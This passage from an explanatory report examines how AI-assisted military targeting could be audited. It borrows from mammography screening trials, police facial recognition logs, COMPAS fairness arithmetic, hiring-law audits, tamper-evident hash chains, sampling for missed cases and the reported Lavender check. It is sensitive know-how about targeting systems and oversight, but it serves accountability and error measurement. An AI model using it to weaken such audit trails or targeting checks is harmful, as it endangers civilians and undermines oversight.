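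Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake, either. ecancer reports an estimate that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram. The others may have been invisible or not yet there.

The trial used version 1.7 of the software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, on another set of examinations, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update apparently helped the software recognise cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they missed.

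MASAI is weaker evidence than it may seem about items that a system never shows to a person, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the launcher example, nobody looks at 199,500 of the 200,000 tiles. Missed cancers also tend to become apparent eventually. The nearest military equivalent would be a launcher firing from a place that the software had marked as empty, and most missed launchers will never do that.

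Random assignment itself would be easier to copy. A commander could randomly assign each tile to either one reviewer or two and compare the results, while still giving every strike the checks the rules require.

### Error rates from police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software raises an alert if a similarity score reaches a threshold, and an officer then decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police publishes a log of each deployment, but nothing comparable exists for AI-assisted strikes. The police log records the place, threshold, watchlist size, number of alerts and what officers did about them.

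The entries up to 16 October in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) total about 2,880 live facial recognition alerts from 4.6 million faces, all at a threshold of 0.64. Officers confirmed that 17 of the alerts were false. The force divides false alerts by faces scanned, which gives a passer-by's risk of being falsely flagged as about 0.0004%, or one in 270,000. Dividing by alerts instead gives the chance that an alert is wrong, about 0.6% or one in 170, which is the rate that matters for a target nomination.

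In a facial recognition trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its precision was therefore zero, even though its false-alert rate per face was about as good as the Metropolitan Police's. By September the trial had cost £320,000 and covered more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

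The London log has faults that an auditor would want to pursue. It lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, three times the number of confirmed false alerts. If all of these were wrong, 2.3% of alerts were false. An entry for Bromley lists seven alerts and four arrests but doesn't classify any of the alerts as true or false. The false-alert rate listed for a deployment in Uxbridge is a hundred times too low, apparently because somebody added a percentage sign to a fraction. These faults don't change the overall findings much, and outsiders could find the mistakes only because the force publishes each deployment separately.

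Differences between groups are harder to judge from such small numbers. In the year to September 2025, the force recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police said that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40%, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people by chance only about 1% of the time. If it was half, this would happen about 5% of the time, which is around the usual cut-off for significance. An auditor would therefore need at least an estimate of the crowd's ethnic mix.

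A log of alerts also can't show recall, since nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure it, Essex Police and researchers from Cambridge University put paid actors' pictures on a watchlist and had them walk past the cameras. The system recognised 50.7% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In a test on recorded footage, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, found that the supplier's software recognised 89%. A force that had commissioned only the NPL test would have thought its system much better at recognising people. Lighting, camera positions or a different software version might explain the difference between the two results.

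The same page describes a more basic mistake. Essex Police had justified its original threshold with NPL results for a different company's software.

NPL also found that longer watchlists produce many more false alerts, because each face is compared with more people. There was one false match per 5,700 faces with 18,000 people on the list, and one per 57,000 with 1,800. After Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, the supplier announced no false matches in 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. NPL's rates would predict about 62 with the longer list and six with the shorter. An improved product might explain the difference, or officers may not have recognised some false matches.

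Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force chose its new threshold of 55. Its scientific adviser said that a higher threshold risked missing dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alerts by 0.23%, which the adviser thought was not worthwhile. But the force does not explain what the 0.23% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of faces scanned, there would be 2,300 more false alerts per million faces, which would break the national limit of one per 1,000, but if it is a percentage of existing false alerts, the increase would be negligible.

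Essex Police stopped its deployments because the Cambridge test found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. NPL measured a recall of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but did not consider the difference significant. Both studies were competent but they disagreed about significance, so the force had to decide which error mattered more to it.

The pause became public through an outside regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection in the UK. The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

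Armed forces could keep a log like London's, at least for readers with clearance, and could hide their own vehicles as test targets in place of the actors. But a drone crew can't check an alert as police officers do, by walking up to the person and asking for identification. Of the ten people in the false alerts of 2024–25, four were never stopped and the others spoke to officers for less than five minutes.

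### Why all the error rates can't be equal

The argument in Essex resembles an earlier one about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score's precision was similar for both groups. Around six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended in each group.

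Both sides had the arithmetic right. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship that connects their figures. If *p* is prevalence, then

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

If two groups have different prevalence, an imperfect system that has the same precision and recall for both must have different false-positive rates. In Broward County, the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. (Records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest, so the ground truth may itself be biased.)

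The launcher detector has the same problem. It has a recall of 80%, a precision of 24% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% in a region where 0.2% of tiles contain a launcher. If engineers tune it to the same precision and recall in a region where 1% of tiles contain one, its false-positive rate there must be 2.5%, so a farmer's lorry is five times as likely to be flagged. If they equalise recall and the false-positive rate instead, precision in the second region rises to 62%, so a flag there is more likely to be correct than in the first. A claim that a system is "unbiased" is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies which rate is equal, and for whom.

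### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits that compare selection rates rather than error rates. Employers who use software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the software selects good candidates.

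In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports may not be violations, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Each employer judges whether its own software does so, and an employer with an unfavorable audit result has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

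Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years.

An armed force could order such audits, and it has the selection rates. But its audits would probably have the same loophole, because commanders can always say that software only informs their decisions. Complaints would be even less effective than in hiring. A rejected job applicant may suspect that software was involved, but Barakat, the survivor near Barisha, could not have known that Maven had detected the vehicle. Selection rates would also be a poor criterion, because a targeting system should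 not select hospitals and barracks at equal rates.

### National audit offices

A national audit office can start an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, and government bodies usually have to answer it. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, tested nine systems against a framework it had published the year before, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three systems met all the basic requirements and six did not. The failures included weak control over outside suppliers, poor protection against unauthorised access and missing checks for bias. One of the six was the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where offences are likely. The Dutch police use it but had not checked it for bias. Predictive policing of this kind can create the feedback loops that Ensign and colleagues describe.

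Most of this work requires no ground truth. An auditor can establish from documents and interviews whether anyone is responsible for a system, who can change it and whether its owners have tested it. Such an audit could have exposed the confusion at Minab over who checked the age of the data. But an organisation can have all the right procedures and still use a detector that misses two-thirds of the cases it is meant to detect.

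Later work has concentrated on finding out which systems exist. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5% of the total appeared in the public register. In a similar 2023 survey by the UK's National Audit Office, 37% of 87 government bodies said they had deployed AI. Such surveys rely on each body knowing which systems it uses, and the al-Rawi case suggests that US Central Command might not know which ones it uses.

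### Which methods carry over

Finding enough repeated cases is less of a problem for military auditors at the triage stage, where the launcher system handles 200,000 tiles a week. It is a serious problem for rare disasters such as a strike on a school, since even the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, could not establish a difference in interval cancers. Unlike sepsis, a military opponent adapts, so even a careful result can go out of date quickly.

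The verdicts below assume that the auditor has clearance and that the force has kept its records.

| Civilian method | Carries over? | What military use changes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing closed software from its stored scores (Epic) | Intact | The method is the same, but fewer cases have a known answer. |
| Using only scores from before people became suspicious (Epic) | Intact | Tasking records must show when analysts took an interest in a site. |
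| Running two versions on the same cases (Epic) | Intact | The silent version can use live data without affecting any decision. |
| Auditing responsibilities and controls (the Netherlands) | Intact | Several organisations and security compartments may hold the evidence. |
| Planting known cases (Essex) | Altered | A force can hide its own vehicles, but an enemy may hide them differently. |
| Random assignment (MASAI) | Altered | Commanders can vary extra review, but not the minimum checks before a strike. |
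| Logging every deployment and false alert (London) | Altered | Cleared readers may see entries that the public can't. |
| Comparing error rates between groups (COMPAS, Essex) | Altered | The groups may be regions, vehicle types or dialects, with very different prevalence. |
| Waiting for missed cases to appear (MASAI) | Mostly not | Only a few misses reveal themselves, and those are not typical. |
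| Asking the person whom the software flagged (London) | Not for air strikes | Nobody can do this from a drone, and afterwards the person may be dead. |
| Relying on complaints to find violations (New York) | Not at all | The people affected rarely know that software played a part. |

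## What must be logged, and what can a log show?

Most of the civilian methods that would work on military systems need records made while the system was in use. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, computed and displayed, and what its users did. Most software already keeps a log, but engineers usually design it to diagnose crashes, so it may hold thousands of lines about memory and network connections and nothing about what a reviewer saw. The best way to design an audit log is to start from the questions an auditor will ask about a decision.

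### The record of one decision

In the launcher example, reviewers wrongly approved 26 tiles. Suppose that one of them showed a fuel lorry. Its record might look like this:

| Auditor's question | What to record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which picture was it, and how old? | Input identifier and date of collection | Tile 148812, collected 3 March |
| Which software scored it? | Model version | Detector 4.2 |
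| Why did the software flag it? | Score and threshold | 0.71, with a threshold of 0.60 |
| Why did a person see it? | Rank | 431st of 1,318 flagged tiles (reviewers saw 500) |
| What did the reviewer see? | Contents of the screen | The tile, a box and the label "launcher, 0.71" |
| What else could the reviewer have seen? | Material available but not shown | An image of the same spot from 23 February |
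| How long did the reviewer take? | Times of opening and decision | 9 March, 14:02:10 to 14:02:19 (9 seconds) |
| What did the reviewer decide? | Decision and reviewer's code | Approved by reviewer 17 |
| Why? | Stated reason | "Size and shape match" |
| Was the decision right? | Later corrections | 14 March: a sharper image shows a fuel lorry |

If the image from 23 February shows the same vehicle at a filling station, the display left out the best evidence against the label. Changing the display might then prevent more errors than retraining reviewer 17, whom an auditor might suspect of carelessness. To test this, the auditor could compare error rates for tiles displayed with and without an earlier image.

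"Available but not shown" has no natural limit, so someone has to set one, such as every image of the same place from the previous 90 days that the reviewer had clearance to see. The software must run that search when the decision is made, because the database will have changed by the time of an audit. Recording the screen is easier, since the software can save a screenshot.

A model version number helps an auditor only if someone has kept that version so it can be run again. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows an imaginary AI purchase through the Pentagon's rules for buying software and finds weak or absent direction on tracing models, governing training data and deciding when to retrain. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office must work out how to apply them. If an office leaves these duties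 out of the contract, the supplier may discard a version the office later needs.

The 199,500 tiles that nobody saw need records too, because an auditor can't sample tiles that were never logged. A short entry with the identifier, date, model version, score and threshold is enough. At 200 bytes each, a week's entries take up about 40 megabytes. Storing the pictures as well, at one megabyte per tile, would take 200 gigabytes a week, or about 10 terabytes a year, which still fits on one large hard drive. Video is harder to keep, since fifty drones filming around the clock at five megabits a second would produce about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a year. A force that can't store all of it could keep everything that led to a nomination and a random sample of the rest.

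The stated reason is as easy to misread as the review time. The reviewer gives it after deciding, perhaps with an auditor in mind. If the reviewer picks it from a menu, it may just be the top item. Typing a proper explanation might take ten seconds, about a seventh of the 72 seconds each decision would get under the US Army's ambitions.

Requiring reasons only for rejections would save time but make approval quicker than rejection, which could increase automation bias. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and rejections avoids this. The auditor can then compare the stated reasons with the logged actions. If a reviewer writes "checked against earlier image" but the log shows that nobody opened one, the reason is false. A match is less conclusive, because a reviewer can open an image without it affecting the decision.

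### Language models

An auditor who has the tile and the right version of the detector can normally reproduce the score. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the log has to contain the answer itself. It must also include the prompt (the user's question or instruction), any standing instructions the software added to it, the model's version and settings, and the documents the tool retrieved. A list of documents that the search found but the tool left out would help an auditor check for omissions.

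*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives an invented example of why the prompt matters. Officers under pressure word their questions urgently when using a chat tool to analyse targets. The urgent wording leads the model to put speed before accuracy, and it misidentifies civilians as targets. Testing had not revealed the problem, and the engineers are surprised by it too.

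An auditor who had only the answers would see mistakes that seem unrelated. If the log also included the prompts, the auditor could compare the error rates after urgent and calm questions. A difference would not prove that urgent wording causes errors, because officers may write urgently when a case is hard. To test that, the auditor would need to rerun the same cases with only the wording changed, which is possible if the log includes the retrieved documents and the force has kept the model.

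### From a conclusion back to its sources

A nomination usually draws on more than one system. Its provenance is the chain from the nomination back through each report, translation and detection to the original inputs. US intelligence agencies had rules about provenance long before they used language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issues these rules as Intelligence Community Directives.

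Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to explain any change from an earlier judgement. It also defines words such as "likely" numerically, in this case as a probability of 55% to 80%. An auditor can therefore check whether launchers turned up in 55% to 80% of the places where analysts called them likely. An analyst who wrote "likely" because the detector's score was 0.71 might do badly on this check, since only 24% of the flagged tiles contain a launcher.

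ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote for each source that supports a judgement. The endnote gives the source's originator, date, classification and an unambiguous identifier that lets an authorised reader find it. Analysts should cite the most original source in a usable form. When the information is much older than the document containing it, they must add a description of the source. A target list issued this year but based on seven-year-old imagery would need such a description if the directive applied to it.

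Suppose a target nomination lists a satellite tile and reports from two agencies as evidence that a missile unit has moved into a valley. If both reports trace back to the same informant, the evidence comes from two independent sources, not three. Software can check for this, but only if every report in the chain still includes its own citations.

The directive has gaps that matter for targeting. It applies only to the types of analytic product that agencies designate, and a detection on a map is probably not one. In a crisis or an urgent military operation, an agency may issue a product first and add the sources up to 30 days later. In a campaign as fast as the 2026 war with Iran, agencies could add the sources for most targets after the strikes. Agencies must keep copies of changeable sources, such as web pages, for at least a year, or for up to five years if the product's judgements cover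 a longer period, but an entry in a target database can last much longer.

A supplementary standard from December 2024 extends the rules to AI. According to Pangea Research's guide for open-source analysts, the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. Readers therefore need to know about a computer-vision model's training data, accuracy and confidence threshold, and a text generator's version and prompt. Federal News Network reports that the standard is unclassified and replaces a 2017 document that was not public, so contractors can now build their products to fit it. But the standard covers open-source and commercial information, so an agency could follow it fully and still leave its classified detectors undocumented.

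Even complete records are of little use if nobody can connect them. The detector, map display, chat tool and target database may each keep a log with its own numbering. At Minab, an analyst's note was in a tool that had no link to the target entry. Each object should get one identifier when it enters the first system, and every later system should record that identifier. Pooling logs from different units also helps to reveal recurring errors. In another of Kwik's invented cases, drones mistake civilians for targets when they see a pattern on local clothing from a particular angle. Each platoon sees only an isolated accident, but someone with all the platoons' logs could notice the similarity.

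### Logging a source without naming it

An informant's name can't go into a log that hundreds of people may read. The log can contain a code instead, while a different office keeps the list that connects codes to names:

1. The office that runs the informant assigns a random code, such as K-4471.
2. It stores the code and the name in an encrypted register. Only that office has the key, or two officials each hold half of it.
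3. Every report based on the informant carries the code and a short description, such as "human source, indirect access, reliable in the past".
4. The log of a nomination lists the codes of all the sources behind it.
5. If an auditor needs to know more about K-4471, the office looks up that one entry and records the request.

The auditor can now count how many nominations relied on K-4471 and how many of those turned out to be wrong, and can notice when two reports share a source, all without learning who the source is. The code must be random. If a program derived the code from the source's name by a published formula, an enemy with a list of suspects could run every name through the formula and look for a match.

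When a US agency removes secret details from a product so that more people can read it, Directive 206 already allows the agency to reduce a citation to an IC Identifier, a number that can stay because it is unclassified. But the number identifies a report, and two reports with different numbers may come from the same informant, so detecting double counting also requires a code for the origin.

Codes don't fully hide a source's identity. If K-4471 appears in 40 reports, all about one village, a reader there could probably guess the name. Changing the code every month makes this harder, but it also hides whether reports from different months share a source. The office that holds the register can answer that question for the auditor with a yes or no.

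The rest of the log is just as useful to a spy. It records where the sensors looked, how old the images were, which scores fell just below the threshold and which launchers the system missed. The prompts reveal what officers wanted to know. An enemy could learn more about hiding a launcher from a stolen log than from a stolen detector. Storing the scores, source codes and corrections separately, each under its own key, limits what a single theft reveals. Another precaution is to record each time someone reads the log. Both measures slow auditors down and give officials a credible argument for recording less.

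### The European Union's logging rules

The EU's AI Act is the most developed civilian model for compulsory logging. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply to a targeting system, but a defence ministry could borrow from its logging rules.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, says the logs are meant to help detect risks and major changes to the system, let the supplier monitor its performance after sale, and let the user monitor its operation. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires suppliers to keep any logs they control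 for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute.

Six months would be too short a time to keep targeting logs. After the Minab strike, that period ended on 28 August, before officials told Bloomberg that they blamed overreliance on Maven. A serious inquiry would normally order everyone to preserve their records, but that order can come only after someone has noticed the mistake.

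The Act's logging rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as the facial recognition that British police use. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Under an equivalent rule, a launcher detector would have to keep the 1,318 flagged tiles but could discard the other 198,682. An auditor could then calculate the detector's precision but not its recall, because any launchers it missed would be in the discarded tiles.

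Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

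Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart had gone out for comment. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is listed with a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of the international standard called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It covered errors in detail, including failed operations and attempts to recover from them, but prescribed no fixed list of fields. A missed launcher is not a failure in this sense, because the detector's program ran normally. An armed force that adopted the standard would still have to add entries for what the reviewer saw and what the system left out.

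### Detecting changes to a log

Someone who wants to protect reviewer 17 or the officer in charge could change nine seconds to ninety in the log. Cryptography can make the change detectable, but it can't prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. An auditor who received the record's hash on 9 March can therefore hash the record again a year later and see whether it has changed.

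Keeping a separate hash for every record would be tedious, and would not reveal a deleted record unless the auditor went through the whole list. A hash chain solves this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = H(record 1)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, record 2)

*h*<sub>3</sub> = H(*h*<sub>2</sub>, record 3)

and so on. Changing or deleting record 2 changes *h*<sub>2</sub>, which changes *h*<sub>3</sub> and every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the operators must regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside their control, such as an inspector. If they do this every hour, a person who wants to falsify a record has less than an hour to do it. Genuine corrections, like the one on 14 March, go in as new records that refer to the old ones.

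A chain has a drawback when the records are secret. To check record 2 against the latest hash, the auditor needs every record after it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes it possible to check one record without seeing any others. With eight records, it works as follows:

1. Hash each record to get *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>8</sub>.
2. Hash these in pairs, so that *b*<sub>1</sub> = H(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>), *b*<sub>2</sub> = H(*a*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>4</sub>), and so on up to *b*<sub>4</sub>.
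3. Hash the results in pairs to get *c*<sub>1</sub> = H(*b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>) and *c*<sub>2</sub> = H(*b*<sub>3</sub>, *b*<sub>4</sub>).
4. Hash those two to get the root, H(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>), and send it to the inspector.

To check record 3, the auditor needs the record and three hashes: *a*<sub>4</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>. The auditor hashes record 3 to get *a*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *a*<sub>4</sub> to get *b*<sub>2</sub>, combines that with *b*<sub>1</sub> to get *c*<sub>1</sub>, and combines that with *c*<sub>2</sub> to get the root. If the result matches the root that the inspector received, record 3 is unchanged. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the check, so checking one tile in a tree of 200,000 takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Outsiders could run the same check if the force published the root.

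The hashes can leak information if the records are easy to guess. Suppose record 4 contains only a map square, a date and a decision. A million squares, 365 dates and two possible decisions make 730 million combinations. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the one that gives *a*<sub>4</sub>. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

These methods protect whatever the operators recorded, including anything false. If the software logged the wrong collection date, the hash will preserve the wrong date. A hash also can't reveal that a record was never made. To find missing records, the auditor has to compare the log with an independent count. If the satellite operator delivered 200,000 tiles and the log has entries for 199,640, somebody needs to explain the other 360.

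Units in the field may also lose their connection for hours or days, especially when the enemy jams it. A laptop can continue its own hash chain and send it in later, but the inspector will have no hash from the offline period to compare it with, so whoever holds the laptop could rewrite that period before reconnecting. Copying each new hash to a second vehicle reduces the risk. Jamming can also cut off the satellite time signal and let the laptops' clocks drift apart. A chain establishes the order of events only on one device, so if the clocks disagree, the inspector may be unable to tell whether a warning reached one laptop before an officer approved the target on another.

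A commander is unlikely to switch off a useful system during an attack because its log has stopped working. The software can at least mark the start and end of any period without a log, so that the auditor knows how many decisions are missing. The auditor shouldn't assume that those decisions were like the logged ones. Units are most likely to lose devices and connections where the fighting is heaviest, and reviewers there probably have the least time to check the software's output.

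## How can error rates be measured when the truth is rarely known?

A complete log records what people and software decided, but an auditor also has to find out which decisions were right. The easiest items to check are those that reviewers have already seen, but in the launcher example, checking only these overstates recall. The week's images contained 400 launchers, of which reviewers saw 240 and approved 216. The true recall was therefore 54%, but an audit of only the launchers that reviewers saw would put it at 90%.

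The gap comes from verification bias. Checking the same 500 tiles more carefully doesn't remove it, because 160 of the missing launchers are in the 199,500 tiles that nobody saw.

### Sampling the unshown items

Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software helps choose which ones its lawyers read. The lawyers then draw a random sample of the unread documents and count the relevant ones. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed items that are relevant. In the launcher example, elusion is 160 out of 199,500, or one tile in about 1,250.

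Such a small share is hard to measure. A random sample of 3,000 unshown tiles contains 2.4 launchers on average, and about one such sample in eleven contains none. When a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true share is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no launchers in 3,000 tiles therefore can't rule out a share of 0.1%, or 200 missed launchers, and recall could be anywhere from 49% to 90%. If the auditor finds two launchers, the best estimate is 133 misses, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 16 to 480.

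ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer. Some lawyers nevertheless settled on a fixed sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation on the number 2399". For the launcher system, two percentage points of the unshown tiles is about 4,000 tiles, or ten times the number of launchers in the week.

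*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises people who quote a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall. The margin on recall depends on how many real cases are in the sample. If an auditor drew 2,399 tiles from all 200,000, about five would contain a launcher, and the margin on recall would be more than 40 percentage points either way.

Random sampling would take too long. To estimate the 160 misses to within 25%, the auditor would need a random sample of about 55,000 tiles, which would take a team that reviews 500 a week more than two years. The auditor can reduce the work by using the detector's own scores. The 818 tiles that it flagged but nobody saw contain 80 of the missed launchers, and the other 198,682 contain the remaining 80. An auditor who checks all 818 will find the first 80, which shows that recall can't be above 68% (216 out of 320).

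Misses among the unflagged tiles are still hard to estimate. If the other 2,182 tiles in a sample of 3,000 come from that group, they contain 0.9 launchers on average, and finding none would still be consistent with about 270 misses in the group. Dividing the group again by score helps. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged tiles with the highest scores contain 60 launchers and the other 188,682 contain 20. The auditor can then sample about 250 flagged tiles, 780 high-scoring unflagged tiles and 1,970 of the rest, and scale each group's results to its full size. The standard error below is the typical error in the estimated number of misses when the true number is 160.

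| How the auditor chooses 3,000 unshown tiles | Launchers expected in the sample | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random from all of them | 2.4 | 102 |
| All 818 flagged tiles and 2,182 others | 81 | 85 |
| From three groups divided by score | 29 | 53 |

The third plan is about as precise as a simple random sample of 11,000 tiles. A single week's estimate is still imprecise, but the auditor can combine several weeks if the software and the terrain haven't changed. The sample needs to include the lowest-scoring tiles, even though they rarely contain anything, because a launcher under unfamiliar netting may score close to zero.

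The auditor's experts also have to judge the sampled tiles correctly. If they mistake one empty tile in 1,000 for a launcher, a simple sample of 3,000 will produce on average three false launchers, more than the 2.4 real ones. They should therefore confirm every apparent launcher with a sharper image or another source.

An elusion test can also overstate recall if the auditor trusts the reviewers' approvals. The reviewers approved 242 tiles. If the auditor counts all of these as launchers and adds the 160 launchers that nobody saw to get the total, recall comes out at 60% instead of 54%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the items that reviewers accepted and rejected as well as those they never saw. The auditor can mix the three samples and give them to an expert who doesn't know which sample each tile came from.

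The timing of a check matters too. Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection of *N* documents that are all relevant, from which a team wants to find half. The team marks *n* random documents in advance and stops when it has come across half of them. On average, the share of the collection it has found by then is

½ × [*n* / (*n* + 1)] × [(*N* + 1) / *N*].

With ten marked documents in a large collection, this is about 45%. The team falls short because it stops the first time its estimate looks good enough, which sometimes happens by luck. An armed force would make a similar mistake if it tested a detector every month and deployed it the first time it passed. A fresh sample drawn after the decision would give an unbiased figure. Lawyers have good reason to be careful about this because courts have penalised parties that missed their stated targets.

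### Planted items and second reviewers

Planting items with known answers avoids much of the difficulty with rare cases. Airports do this with X-ray screening. Software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag, and afterwards shows the screener a message that it was a test.

A planted item tests only the stages it passes through. If the auditor puts it straight into the reviewers' queue, it tests only the reviewers. If the auditor adds 100 launcher tiles to the incoming images, they test the detector, the ranking and the reviewers together. If the reviewers approve 54 of those tiles, the estimated recall is 54% with a margin of about 10 percentage points, which is much narrower than the margin from 2,399 random tiles.

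About 60 of those planted tiles would reach the reviewers' queue, so the force must make room for them or they will push out real ones. It also has to make sure that nobody nominates one as a target. Each planted tile could carry a tag that reviewers can't see but that stops it at the next stage. Another complication is that people tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare. Planted items make them less rare, so reviewers may do better during the test than they did before it. (This is a bigger concern at airports than in the launcher queue, where nearly half of the tiles already contain a launcher.)

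The main weakness of planted items is that they represent only what the auditor thought of. Launchers pasted into old pictures may be easier to detect than real ones, and an enemy may hide its launchers in ways the auditor did not expect. A good score on planted items should therefore not replace sampling.

Blind second review is useful for items whose answers nobody knows. The second reviewer sees the tile without the box, the label or the first reviewer's verdict. If the two work independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many launchers both missed:

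total launchers ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

Suppose the second team finds 200 launchers in the 500 tiles, and 180 of them are among the 216 that the first team found. The formula gives 216 × 200 / 180 = 240, which is correct. But people often miss the same things. If that raised the overlap to 195, the formula would give about 222, which is 18 too few. Agreement between reviewers is also poor evidence when the picture is misleading, because two people can independently mistake a good decoy for a launcher.

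### The reported check of Lavender

The best-known sample check of a military system became public through six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham (2024) interviewed for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender, software used in the Gaza war, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

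About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that the system was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was a man.

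The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target. Part of this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, quoted by Abraham, in which the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions.

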